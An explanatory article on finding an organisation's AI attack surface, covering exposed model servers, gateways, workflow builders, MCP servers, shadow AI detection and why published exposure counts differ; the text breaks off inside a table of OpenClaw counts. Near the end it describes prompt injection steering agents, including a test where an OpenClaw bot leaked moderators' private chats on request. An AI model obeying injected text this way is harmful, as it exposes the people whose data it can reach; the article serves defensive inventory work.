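# Inventorying an organisation's AI attack surface: internet-facing tools, vendor AI and shadow deployments

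## What counts as an AI asset, and why ordinary inventories miss it

An organisation's attack surface is every point where an outsider could try to get into its systems, interfere with them or take data out. This definition follows the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An exposure is a condition that lets an attacker reach or misuse something on that surface, such as an open port, a missing login or an unpatched flaw. Security teams keep track of what they have to protect in an asset inventory, which lists the devices, software, accounts and data the organisation depends on, and a server left off that list will probably not get its updates.

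AI software now belongs in an organisation's inventory. Companies run language models on their own machines, rent access to larger ones, and buy office software with built-in AI features. An AI asset is anything an organisation runs or relies on that serves, connects to or acts through an AI model, together with the accounts and keys it uses. An API key is a long secret string that a program presents to a service in place of a password. Keys need the same attention as the software because anyone who copies one can use the service at the owner's expense.

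### What a conventional inventory already holds

Most inventories draw on a few standard tools. Device-management software lists the laptops, phones and servers that the IT department administers. A vulnerability scanner probes the network and lists the machines that respond, the software they run and their known flaws. The cloud provider's console lists the virtual machines, databases and storage in each account the company pays for.

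The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes a widely used checklist of security controls that also begins with inventories. Control 1 covers user devices, network equipment, servers and other connected hardware, including machines in the cloud. Control 2 covers operating systems and applications, and is meant to ensure that only authorised software can run.

*Binding Operational Directive 23-01*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), requires federal agencies to run asset discovery every seven days to find the machines that have an address on the network. Every fourteen days, agencies must start vulnerability enumeration, which checks each machine for outdated versions, missing updates and bad settings. The directive excludes short-lived assets, such as containers (packaged programs that start in seconds and often disappear the same day),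 and software that a third party runs as a service. CISA (2022) adds in the accompanying guidance that the requirements do not cover software management. An agency could therefore comply in full and still have no list of its AI tools.

### One request through a small system

Suppose someone in sales uses an internal chat page to ask whether a customer's contract allows a price rise. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of the route such a question takes. A user interface forwards it to a serving framework, an inference engine runs the model, and the answer returns the same way. Companies often add several more components around that core.

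The chat interface is a web application such as Open WebUI. It stores user accounts and whatever people have typed or pasted into it, such as customers' names and contract terms in a sales department. Often it also holds an API key for the service behind it. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), a second-hand summary of a scan by the security firm Intruder, mentions chatbots whose full conversation histories anyone could read and services built on Anthropic's Claude that exposed API keys in plain text.

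Before passing the question to a model, the application looks for relevant documents. It converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then searches a vector database, which indexes documents in the same way, for the closest matches. Someone must first have loaded the contracts into this database, which usually keeps their text in short passages. An attacker who can read the database can therefore read the contracts. The access rules on the original folder do not protect this copy unless someone has recreated them in the database.

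The question and the retrieved passages then go to an AI gateway such as LiteLLM, which forwards requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. The internet-scanning company Censys (2026) points out that a single compromised LiteLLM gateway exposes the key to every provider behind it.

A flaw that LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed in April 2026 shows how such a compromise can happen. The flaw was in the database query that the gateway uses to check a caller's key. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected. The flaw is identified as CVE-2026-42208. A CVE is a public identifier for a known software flaw, which lets scanner reports and vendor notices refer to the same thing. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) record gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines how easily an attacker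 can use a flaw with how much harm it does. An attacker can exploit this one over a network connection to the gateway, without logging in.

CVSS measures what an attacker could do, while the KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used, including CVE-2026-42208. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) dates the catalogue to 2021. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* cites the security firm Sysdig, which saw attackers target database tables containing sensitive information within days of the announcement. According to CyberScoop, a KEV listing also affects how fast federal agencies must patch, and they have three days to fix the worst cases.

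The OSV record rates the LiteLLM flaw as having no effect on other systems, which seems inconsistent with Censys's point about provider keys. How well the rating fits a particular gateway depends on which keys its owner stored there and what those keys can do. Vulnerability scanners do not normally report either.

The gateway may send the question to an outside provider such as OpenAI. If the company runs its own model, the question goes to a model server, such as Ollama or vLLM, usually on a machine with expensive graphics processors whose computing power is itself worth stealing. Ollama requires no login by default, so, as Hou and colleagues explain, a stranger who can reach the server can list the installed models, run one or delete one, each with a single request. They also cite a 2024 flaw in Ollama that let attackers run their own code on the machine.

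Now the salesperson wants the answer turned into a letter, sent to the customer and logged. A workflow builder such as n8n or Langflow connects the model to the mail system and the customer database. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* that n8n servers store the credentials for every service their workflows use. A break-in at one server can therefore give an attacker access to many others. Workflow builders can also run code as part of their normal work, which makes flaws in them unusually serious. Censys counts 18 CVEs in Langflow between 2024 and 2026, four of them in the KEV catalogue, and several of the flaws let an attacker without a login run code on the server.

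An MCP server makes similar connections for AI agents. It is a program that offers a tool or data source, such as customer database search, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for these connections. The server often holds a credential for the system behind it. If it does not check who is calling, any caller can act with that credential's rights.

The boundary of the agent itself is the hardest to define. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) describes agents as combining language models with tool use, data retrieval and automated decisions across several layers of a company's systems. A coding assistant, for example, commonly runs on a developer's laptop with the developer's permissions, so it may be able to read source code, open files that contain passwords, and run commands. An attacker who can steer it, perhaps through instructions hidden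 in a document it reads, may be able to do much of what the developer can.

### Who can see each asset, and who can fix it

The same product can enter an organisation by different routes, and the route largely determines what the security team can do about it. If the company's engineers run n8n on a company server, the security team can scan the machine, log in, read its settings and have the engineers install an update. Responsibility is clear as long as the inventory lists an owner.

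The customer sees much less when a vendor runs the AI. CISA acknowledges in its guidance that many agencies use software services they cannot scan themselves. The vendor patches the software, and the customer learns about a flaw when the vendor announces it. The customer can still switch off a feature, replace a key or withdraw a permission on its own side of the connection.

Many of those permissions are OAuth grants. OAuth is the mechanism behind the screen that asks a user to let one application read mail or files in another. If the user approves, the first application receives a token, a credential that works without the user's password, often until it expires or someone revokes it. An employee can give an AI note-taker access to a company calendar this way in a few seconds. The note-taker runs entirely on the vendor's machines, but the security team can find the grant in the calendar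 system's administration console.

Shadow deployments are AI tools and services that staff use without approval or record. The security team has only traces of them, such as network traffic, an expense claim or an OAuth grant. The company's control over a tool depends on where it is. The company can remove a program from a company laptop. If an employee has pasted contracts into a personal chatbot account, the company can block the site on its own network, but it has no administrator access to the account and must ask the employee to delete the material. Approving a useful tool after the fact may be better than removing or blocking it, because the company can then name an owner and keep the tool patched.

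### Why the usual records miss these assets

People can install much of this software in minutes, far less time than a purchase or a security review takes. For example, Pogorelec reports that OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI agent, gained a control panel in its 5 January 2026 release, that Censys saw two exposed panels six days later, and that there were 85,478 by 7 April. The count covers the whole internet, including hobbyists, so it does not measure companies' behaviour, but it shows how little time a scanner's makers may have to add a fingerprint, the feature of a service's response that identifies the software. Until they do, the scanner may find the machine but report only an unnamed web service.

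According to Censys, the total amount of exposed AI software grew by more than 60% in the nine months to July 2026. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Censys's chief executive, Zakir Durumeric, as saying that companies had trouble tracking their software even before employees began building their own AI applications. Censys sells scanning that would help with this, but his point is consistent with CISA's 2022 guidance, which warned that inactive machines can drop out of a management tool and need to be rediscovered.

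A weekly scan misses any container that starts and stops between scans, even though it may have held live keys while it ran. Containers that stay up can also be hard to identify. In April 2025, Hou and colleagues used an internet search engine for devices to find 320,102 public services. Over 50,000 of them reported no valid operating system, and more than 90,000 gave only a generic server name. The researchers suspect that containers and scripted installations hide these details, which makes it harder to tell what needs patching.

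Ordinary inventories miss Python packages because many of them never pass through an installer that the operating system registers. A developer can use one command to download a package and everything it depends on into a project folder. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public Python package index. Installing the later version was enough to trigger a credential stealer, even if nobody ran LiteLLM, according to *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026). The stealer took cloud credentials, API keys and database passwords, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, which puts the package's downloads at over 95 million a month. The researchers who raised the alarm had the package only because a plugin for the coding assistant Cursor depended on it.

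PyPI quarantined the package within hours, so a search for it the next day could find nothing on a machine whose passwords had already been stolen. Datadog Security Labs advises defenders to treat every machine or automated build job that installed either version as having exposed all its credentials, and to check for more than the package's presence. An inventory of what is installed today cannot identify all those machines, so the team also needs a history of what was installed, including on build machines that no longer exist.

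Vendor AI may require no installation. A supplier can add an assistant to software that the company has used for years, changing the flow of data but not the inventory entry. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI embedded in existing systems may make an inventory hard to keep current, and that it is not always easy to identify, especially in third-party products. Accounts that individuals open with a personal email address are even harder to see, because they add no server to the network and no charge to the company's cloud bill.

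How much of this calls for new methods is debatable. Megas and colleagues hold that standard practice applies to inventories of an organisation's AI systems and its suppliers' services. They recommend listing models, APIs, keys, agents, data and permissions, but only in the part of their NIST draft about AI that defends against attacks. That restriction is hard to justify, because a sales chatbot has keys and permissions too. CIS (2026) went further in April 2026, releasing separate guides for language models, agents and MCP, written with two security vendors, though these also extend its existing controls. In May 2026, NIST (2026) was still working through more than 1,400 comments on its draft, and participants in its January workshop had asked for help with implementation.

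## Finding AI services that can be reached from the internet

A security team can find some of an organisation's unrecorded AI software by searching, as an attacker would, for internet-facing services, meaning those that anyone can reach from the public internet. This search, called external discovery, does not rely on staff to report what they have installed, so it can find a server that nobody remembered to list. It will not find vendor AI or a tool on a laptop behind the office firewall.

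### From a list of addresses to an owner

The team first lists the organisation's own blocks of internet addresses, the addresses its cloud accounts are using, and its domain names. The cloud addresses have to come from the provider's console. Amazon's network held 88,257 of the 320,102 services that Hou and colleagues found, and the public registration record for such an address normally names Amazon, not the customer. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) describes the same problem with industrial equipment on mobile networks, where the records often name the telecoms company. The list also has to be current, because cloud providers reassign addresses that customers give up, and a team working from an old list may scan someone else's server.

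Searching public Certificate Transparency logs for the company's domain brings up hostnames that may appear in no other record. A website needs a certificate to offer an encrypted connection, and the authorities that issue certificates record them in these logs. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes how Intruder used the logs to look for AI services across the internet. The firm collected hostnames that began with "ai" or "llm" or were associated with popular self-hosted AI products, and found just over two million hosts and about a million exposed services. Searching by name works because people tend to name a server after what it does. It misses servers with uninformative names, servers without certificates, and servers that use a wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain without listing them.

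A scanner then tries to connect to everything on the list. A machine can accept connections on any of 65,535 numbered ports, and many AI products have a default port. Ollama's is 11434. *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the small security blog CyberDesserts, reports that 79.8% of the Ollama servers listed in Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, were on that port. A team that checked only the default could therefore miss about one in five Ollama servers.

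An open port shows only that a service is listening. To identify the product, the scanner sends a web request and compares the response with known fingerprints. An Ollama server returns the words "Ollama is running". Open WebUI puts its name in the page title, and llama.cpp, another program for running models, puts its name in a header sent before the page. A scanner can also compare the site's icon or request a path that only one product uses. Requiring two of these to match reduces mistakes, because unrelated websites can share a port number or a word in the title.

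The team next confirms the software version, since a CVE usually applies only to some versions. Ollama returns its version number in response to a simple request. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys could read a version on 89% of exposed n8n servers. For the remaining 11%, someone would have to log in and check.

One harmless request is usually enough to find out whether a service requires a login. The request can ask Ollama for its list of installed models, or an MCP server for its list of tools, and neither request runs a model or a tool. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) describes a scan that recorded the tools and data sources each server advertised without calling any of them. A 401 or 403 response code means the server refused the request, and 200 means it accepted. The team should still read the content of any 200 response, because some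 systems return the same generic page for every request.

Intruder also sent the prompt "Hello" to Ollama servers. Some replies came from systems that appeared to handle medical questions or manage cloud services. A reply proves that a stranger can use the model. But when a company tests its own server, a reply adds little to what the model list has already shown, and prompting an agent might trigger actions in whatever it controls.

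Finally, the team finds an owner who can fix the problem. Good leads include the cloud account, the person who requested the certificate or domain record, and whoever opened the firewall port.

### What hides a service from a scan

Many services sit behind a reverse proxy, a server that accepts requests and forwards them to the application. A scanner then finds port 443, the standard port for encrypted websites, and perhaps a header naming nginx, a common proxy program. Hinton reports that 67% of exposed n8n servers had no proxy in front of their service port, so about a third did. CyberDesserts suggests that proxies also explain why public search engines list so few vLLM servers. A proxy can add a login, but one that forwards every request makes the AI service harder to recognise without making it safer. A scanner has to request the product's own paths on every web port to find such a service.

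Moving a service to an unusual port also defeats a simple scan, so it may hide the service from the company's own security team while attackers still find it. CyberDesserts ran a decoy imitating 13 AI-related services for 72 hours. One group of seven addresses sent 75.7% of the traffic, and its software tried the same list of 491 paths on every port it found open. Across all visitors, 79.6% of requests for AI-specific paths went to ports other than the product's default.

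Scanners also struggle with IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, because it has too many addresses to try one by one. Censys scans all of the older system, IPv4, which has about 4.3 billion addresses. A scanner that tries a million addresses a second could check one port on all of them in about 72 minutes. A single standard IPv6 subnet, the block that one office network might use, has 2<sup>64</sup> addresses, and the same scanner would need more than 580,000 years. The team therefore has to take IPv6 addresses from domain records and the cloud console.

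A team needs to scan both by address and by name, because each method finds servers the other misses. One address can serve many sites, so some servers respond only to requests that include the right hostname. This was true of 38.5% of the MCP services in Censys's scan. More than 210,000 of the services in Hou and colleagues' data had no valid domain name, so a search that starts from names would have missed them.

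Searching Shodan or Censys is quick, but finding nothing there is only weak evidence that nothing is exposed. By the end of CyberDesserts' 72-hour deployment of 13 decoy services, Shodan had listed one and Censys six. This was a single deployment, and Shodan's paid on-demand scans might have found more.

### Hou and colleagues' 320,102 services

Hou and colleagues' count, made in April 2025 and published in March 2026, is the most detailed academic one. They chose 15 widely used products and wrote fingerprint queries for them in FOFA, a search engine similar to Shodan. They checked samples of the results by hand and refined queries that returned unrelated sites, ending with an average false positive rate of 2.8%. They also collected 158 API endpoints (paths that each accept a particular kind of request from a program) from the products' documentation and sorted them into 12 groups, such as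 text generation, model management and file handling. They then sent requests to these endpoints without logging in.

| Product | Fingerprint | Services found | Responded without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama (model server) | FOFA's product label; port 11434 | 155,423 | 14.69% |
| Open WebUI (chat interface) | page title; port 8080 | 37,242 | 0.02% |
| Jan (chat interface) | page title; port 1337 | 28,445 | 1.84% |
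| NextChat (chat interface) | page title "ChatGPT Next Web" | 25,883 | 0.07% |
| Jupyter Notebook (coding environment) | page title | 24,531 | 6.63% |
| ComfyUI (image generation) | page title; port 8188 | 15,219 | 5.72% |
| Gradio (model demos) | page title; port 7860 | 9,729 | 0.06% |
| vLLM (model server) | page title; port 8000 | 6,077 | 0.32% |
| FastAPI (web framework) | page title | 4,526 | excluded |
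| llama.cpp (model server) | header | 4,234 | 7.53% |
| AnythingLLM (document chat) | page title; port 3001 | 3,766 | excluded |
| GPT4All (model server) | page title; port 5001 | 2,572 | 3.14% |
| Text Generation Web UI (chat interface) | page text | 2,051 | 0.31% |
| Ray Serve (model server) | page text; port 8265 | 365 | 1.06% |
| Llamafile (model server) | page text | 39 | 10.19% |

The researchers excluded FastAPI and AnythingLLM because these lack standard, comparable endpoints. Llamafile's 10.19% rests on four servers.

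Hou and colleagues said they would test a random sample for each product, with the sample size given by n = Z²p(1 − p)/e². Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected share, and e is the margin of error. With e at 0.05 and p at 0.5, which gives the largest sample, n is 384. They give 378 for a population of 22,832, which requires dividing 384 by 1 + 383/22,832, a standard finite population correction that their printed formula leaves out. Either sample size would have been too small for the safest products. At Open WebUI's rate of 0.02%, the sample would probably have contained no responding server. The published rates avoid this problem because they divide by every service found, for example 7 responses from 37,242 Open WebUI servers.

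The paper's abstract says that Ollama responded to over 35% of requests, while its introduction says over 10%. The results explain the difference. To limit the burden on other people's servers, the researchers first tested a sample of 877 Ollama servers, of which 309 (35.23%) responded. Excluding responses that were generic text with no real data left 134 servers (15.28%). The researchers then tested all 155,423 servers and got responses from 22,831. The resulting rate of 14.69% is the best figure to quote.

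Even that figure covers very different kinds of access. Of the Ollama servers, 14.48% returned their version number and 4.50% returned their list of installed models, but only 0.19% responded at the endpoint that generates text. The last number probably understates how many servers strangers could have used to generate text, because Hou and colleagues say they sent only read-only requests, and Ollama generates text only when a caller submits a prompt.

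Some owners may not have known their servers were public. Many of the certificates carried the name "localhost", which means "this machine only", and the researchers take this as a sign that people expected the service to stay private.

### Thousands of services under one domain

The data contain 6,206 services on just two addresses, all under one Spanish domain whose name suggests a sushi restaurant. Eight other domains, with names suggesting a law site, a DJ and a painter, among others, have between about 500 and 2,300 services each. Hou and colleagues note that none of the domains belongs to a recognised AI provider and suggest that someone was mass-producing servers from ready-made templates.

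The two addresses do not show how many machines were involved, because both belong to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites from shared addresses. The mix of products is stronger evidence. The sushi domain supposedly hosted 3,192 copies of ComfyUI, which normally needs an expensive graphics processor, along with 1,670 of Jan, 967 of llama.cpp and smaller numbers of five other products. The proportions are much the same on all nine domains, with Jan always making up between 25% and 28% of the total, and nine unrelated businesses are unlikely to have chosen the same mix. One operator probably ran websites that returned text resembling AI products for any hostname under the domain, either as decoys or as automatically generated pages.

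If so, the overall total changes little, because the nine domains account for only 14,204 entries, or 4.4%. But they make up 47% of the ComfyUI entries and 53% of those for llama.cpp. If none of the ComfyUI entries on these domains was real and none responded, about 10.8% of genuine ComfyUI servers would be open to strangers, nearly double the published 5.72%. These entries are also hard to reconcile with a false positive rate of 2.8%. The manual checks looked at titles, headers and similar details, so a page that imitated them well could have passed.

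Jan's total may also be unreliable. Its listed port is 1337, but 28,421 of its 28,445 entries were on port 443. Jan is also a first name and an abbreviation of January, so searching page titles for it could pick up ordinary websites.

A team can check for this kind of error on its own domains by requesting a made-up hostname. If the same "AI service" appears there, the fingerprint has matched a catch-all page.

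### Censys's count and its revision

In its final report of October 2026, Censys (2026) put the growth in exposed AI software at 63%. Pogorelec reports 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, across 44 products, with n8n alone on 113,926 of them. Much of the growth came from the agent OpenClaw. Sabin reports more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels, none of which existed in October 2025. Without them, growth would have been roughly 30%, although some of those addresses may also run other AI products. Sabin cautions that the count does not show how many of these systems an attacker could exploit.

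An earlier preview from Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000, for 43 products. The final report lowered both totals by about a tenth, although it covered one more product. Servers that went offline during the summer could explain a lower figure for July but not for the previous October, so Censys must have changed what it counted. It probably removed false matches. In August it removed hosts from its count of industrial systems because they were likely not real devices, and a similar clean-up of the AI data would produce this pattern. Neither the preview nor the reports by Pogorelec and Sabin give a reason for the change. The growth rate changed only slightly, from about 61% to 63%, so it is more reliable than either total.

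Censys's count of MCP servers is newer and less stable. The company began looking for them on 24 April 2026 and had found 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses four days later. By 6 May it had found more than 21,000 services. Most of that rise probably came from the scanner reaching more of the internet, since people are unlikely to have put 8,500 new servers online in eight days. In December 2025 the security-ratings company Bitsight had found about 1,000, but it counted only servers with no authorisation controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025).

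The number also depends on whether one counts services or addresses. One address in Censys's data hosted 177 MCP services, apparently because it was a proxy in front of many servers. Judging by tool names, 1,056 services gave access to databases and 687 could control the system they ran on. About 90 tools were called "run_command" or something similar. Censys did not test whether any of the tools worked. It also suspected that one server advertising production database settings and API keys was a honeypot, a decoy set up to record attacks.

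### Why counts of exposed Ollama servers differ so much

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 175,000. The lowest probably comes from a 2025 Cisco study that searched Shodan. The highest comes from *Silent Brothers*, a joint project between Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne.

| Ollama servers | Who counted | Method | Period |
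|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,100 | Cisco | search in Shodan | 2025 |
| over 5,200 | Marr | hostnames from certificate logs | not stated |
| 25,000–30,000 | CyberDesserts | Shodan and Censys compared | 11 May 2026 |
| 155,423 | Hou and colleagues | search in FOFA | April 2025 |
| 175,000 | SentinelLABS | repeated scans added together | 293 days |

Much of the highest figure is due to its long time window, because SentinelLABS counted every host it saw over 293 days, including any that were online only for an afternoon. A server on a home connection whose address changes every few weeks could be counted many times. A persistent core of 23,000 hosts generated most of the activity, and that number is a better guide to how many servers an attacker would find on a given day.

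Hou and colleagues' count needs a different explanation, because it came from the search engine FOFA at one point in time. Only 32,355 of their 155,423 Ollama entries (21%) were on the default port, 11434, compared with about 80% in Shodan's data. The ten most common ports together held about 44,000 entries, and the other 72% were scattered over less common ports. FOFA may check more ports than Shodan, but real owners have little reason to scatter their servers so widely. Decoys that imitate many products on many ports would produce this pattern and would also explain the generic responses that the researchers had to remove.

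The larger counts are much closer once the doubtful entries are removed. Hou and colleagues found 32,355 servers on the default port and 22,831 that gave a real response, SentinelLABS found a core of 23,000, and CyberDesserts estimated 25,000 to 30,000. These figures measure somewhat different things in different months, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, they suggest that tens of thousands of Ollama servers, not hundreds of thousands, are reachable at any one time.

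The small counts come from narrow searches. Intruder could find only servers with a certificate and a hostname that suggested an AI service, and a strict Shodan query misses any server that does not match it exactly.

Intruder sent the prompt "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers that listed a model, and 1,652 of them (about 31%) replied. The other 69% were not necessarily protected, because a server that shows strangers its list of models is already partly open. Some may have been too slow or too short of memory to reply. Marr also reports that 518 of the models passed requests on to well-known commercial ones, which would let strangers use paid services through someone else's server.

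Marr's conclusion that the problem is growing has weak support. It rests on comparing the 31% with an 18% rate in Cisco's study, but the two companies chose their servers in different ways. Comparisons within Intruder's scan are more reliable. Among workflow builders, the scan found no login on 25 of more than 300 Langflow servers and 92 of more than 2,650 Flowise servers. For Open WebUI, the figure was 24 of more than 12,000. Hou and colleagues also found Ollama far more open than Open WebUI, despite using a different search method and test. The difference fits the products' defaults, since Open WebUI prompts users to create an account and Ollama does not.

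### What the counts can tell one organisation

These totals don't show how likely a particular company is to have an exposed AI server. Estimating that would require knowing how many of the servers belong to companies, and Hou and colleagues could not separate businesses from hobbyists. Rapid growth in exposed servers across the internet also doesn't mean that a given company's exposure is growing.

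The counts are more useful for planning a scan. Based on them, it seems sensible to look for n8n and Ollama early, because both are common, and to treat any reachable Ollama server as open until a test shows otherwise. The counts also show that a scan limited to default ports or known hostnames will miss many services.

Outsiders may already be looking for an organisation's AI services. Hinton reports that the cyber-risk company KYND launched a service in September 2026 that lets insurers detect AI on an applicant's internet-facing systems without asking the applicant. A company's insurer could therefore ask about a server that the company's own security team doesn't know about.

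A team can estimate how many services it is still missing by comparing two of its own lists. Suppose an external scan confirms 20 AI services, the cloud console shows 15 that are open to the internet, and 10 appear on both lists. The scan has found 10 of the console's 15, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all exposed AI services, the total is about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are probably still unknown. The true number is likely to be higher, because a server that is easy to find by one method is often easy to find by the other, and both methods would miss a forgotten server in an account that nobody listed.

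## Finding AI that staff and teams have set up without approval

External scanning finds only services that face the internet. Most shadow deployments don't, so a security team has to look for them in the company's records, such as network logs, bills and lists of installed programs.

An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot website sends data to another company but leaves no software to patch. The security team needs to know what the employee sent and whether an approved account would do the same job. Engineers who start a model server or a workflow builder create a system that needs updates, a login, an owner and a safe place for its keys. Hinton reports that, in Censys's view, developers who build with AI coding assistants often leave the settings permissive.

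Network addresses help tell these cases apart. Visits to chatgpt.com from a laptop in office hours usually mean that a person is using the chatbot. Programs use a different address, api.openai.com, so steady requests to it from a server at three in the morning mean that somebody has built software that calls OpenAI's models.

### What each internal record can show

Before a laptop opens a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The company's DNS log records which machine looked up which site. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026) describes a dashboard that uses lookups of openclaw.ai to find OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. A lookup alone is weak evidence, since an employee who only read the project's website leaves the same record. A web proxy, which relays staff's web traffic, can also record how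 much data they send, and a large upload to a chatbot site is worth asking about.

Neither log covers a phone on mobile data or a home laptop that bypasses the company's network. Both logs also reveal people's browsing history, including medical searches and job applications. The team can avoid much of that intrusion by automatically comparing the logs with a list of AI domains and keeping only the matches, though it will then miss any service too new to be on the list.

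Monitoring software on laptops and servers records which programs are running, which account started them and which packages are installed. It can find a model server that never contacts an outside provider. Microsoft (2026) published searches for an agent's name in the last 30 days of process records, with a separate version for containers in the cloud. A program that last ran before then won't appear, so the team should also check installed files. Contractors' laptops often lack the monitoring software. The main privacy risk is that the recorded commands can include passwords and the names of personal files.

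Browser extensions need a separate check because they run inside a program that the company has already approved. An extension that summarises web pages may be able to read everything the employee opens, including webmail and customer records. A company that manages its staff's browsers can list the extensions and their permissions, but it won't see extensions in a browser that an employee installed privately. If staff use personal profiles at work, the list may also reveal things about their private lives. Many coding assistants are extensions to a code editor. One of Microsoft's searches looks for new files in the extensions folder of the popular editor VS Code.

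OAuth grants show which outside applications can read company mail, files or calendars. Microsoft's search lists each high-privilege application with its publisher, its permissions and the number of users who agreed to them. Applications with lower privileges appear only if the team removes the high-privilege filter. The records leave out any tool that an employee signs up for with an email address and password, and they still include tools that people tried once and forgot. Those old grants are still worth removing, because a thief who steals the tokens from the vendor can use them. Since the records cover only company accounts, checking them intrudes little on staff.

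Cloud audit logs record who created a machine, opened a firewall port or switched on a hosted model, and the bill shows what it cost. A new charge for graphics processors often means that someone is running a model server. A small model on an ordinary machine looks like any other workload, and a cloud account that someone pays for with a personal card appears in neither the company's logs nor its bill. Microsoft's *Review AI agent, model, and app inventory* describes a dashboard that lists agents, models, MCP servers and other AI applications. A second view covers AI hosted on Microsoft's own cloud and adds cost and usage. The dashboard draws on Microsoft's agent registry and data-protection service, so it will probably miss a server that a team rented elsewhere. Audit logs mostly describe machines, but if a company also stores the text of requests to its hosted models, it will keep whatever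 staff typed.

Code repositories can reveal AI projects through the API keys that developers leave in them. Many providers begin their keys with a recognisable prefix, so a scanner can identify the provider, the project and the person who added the key. The scan has to cover old versions of the code too, because a key deleted from the current version remains in the history. It will miss teams that store their keys properly, but checking the lists of packages that projects depend on can find some of them. The scan intrudes little on privacy if it stays within company repositories, but its report should show only part of each key so that nobody can steal working keys from it.

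Configuration files give the most detail about agents and the most direct record of what they can reach. A coding assistant typically keeps a small text file that names the MCP servers it can call and the command that starts each one. However, a listed connection may never have been used, and connections that a vendor stores on its own servers don't appear. These files often contain keys, and the folders around them can hold whole conversations, so a scanner should collect only the names of the connections.

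Expense claims show paid subscriptions, including ones staff use only at home. They arrive weeks late, omit free tools, and may describe a subscription only as "software". The finance department already holds the claims, so searching them by vendor name reveals little new information.

Asking staff is the only way to learn what a tool is for, and often the only way to find a free chatbot on a personal phone. People who expect punishment will keep quiet, and others may not realise that a product they use contains AI. A company can improve the answers by promising not to discipline anyone who declares a tool by a certain date. It should ask which tools people use and what kinds of company data go into them, but not about private use.

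### Estimating what the records have missed

A team can compare two internal records to estimate how many services are missing from both, just as it can with an external scan and the cloud console. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch carry a mark.

As an invented illustration, suppose proxy logs show 60 AI services, OAuth records show 40, and 24 appear in both. The team has seen 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different services. The proxy logs contain 24 of the 40 services in the OAuth records, or 60%. If they also contain 60% of all the AI services in use, the total is

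60 × 40 / 24 = 100,

and 24 services remain unseen. Chance alone makes this uncertain. With numbers this small, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 80 to 120.

As with external scans, a larger error arises because services that are easy to find in one list are often easy to find in the other. A note-taker with 300 users leaves plenty of web traffic and plenty of OAuth grants, while a tool that one person tried twice leaves little of either. The same three totals can then come from a much larger population:

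| Services | In use | In proxy logs | In OAuth records | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used | 40 | 30 | 28 | 21 |
| Rarely used | 120 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 160 | 60 | 40 | 24 |

Within each row, the lists are independent. The proxy logs catch 75% of the widely used services and 25% of the rarely used ones, whether or not the OAuth records also show them. But 21 of the 24 services on both lists are widely used, which makes the proxy logs look more complete than they are. The formula therefore estimates 100 services when there are 160, and the team would believe it had missed 24 when it had missed 84.

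Poor matching raises the estimate instead. An OAuth record may give a product's name while the proxy log gives a domain that doesn't resemble it. If the team missed six of the 24 matches, the formula would give 60 × 40 / 18, or about 133.

The estimate excludes services that could never appear in either list, such as a chatbot on a personal phone. The team can check the estimate against a third record, such as expense claims. Suppose the claims name 20 AI tools, and only 12 of them (60%) are among the 76 already seen. If the total were 100, the team would have seen 76% of all tools. Dividing 76 by 0.6 gives a total of about 127, and the gap between the two estimates is a reason to keep looking.

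### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own computer, sends prompts to a model such as Claude or GPT, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram. It can send email, control a browser and run commands. Users extend it with "skills", which are packages of instructions and code. Many skills come from a public registry called ClawHub.

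As with a coding assistant, text that the agent reads can steer it. In a CrowdStrike test, an OpenClaw bot answered questions in a chat server's public channel and also had access to private channels. When a message in the public channel asked it to repeat what it found elsewhere, it publicly posted the moderators' private conversation. Microsoft advises treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off ordinary workstations. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, is easier to install, but the sandbox that confines the code the agent runs is still off by default.

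The project was called Clawdbot until 27 January 2026, when it became Moltbot after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and it was renamed OpenClaw by the end of that week. Over the same few days, the number of copies exposed to the internet rose from around 1,000 to more than 21,000, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*.

Other counts soon followed. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported a much higher count from the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard. A Censys figure for the end of March comes second-hand from longform.social, a personal blog.

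| Date in 2026 | Exposed copies | Who counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 | Censys | Pogorelec |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Censys |
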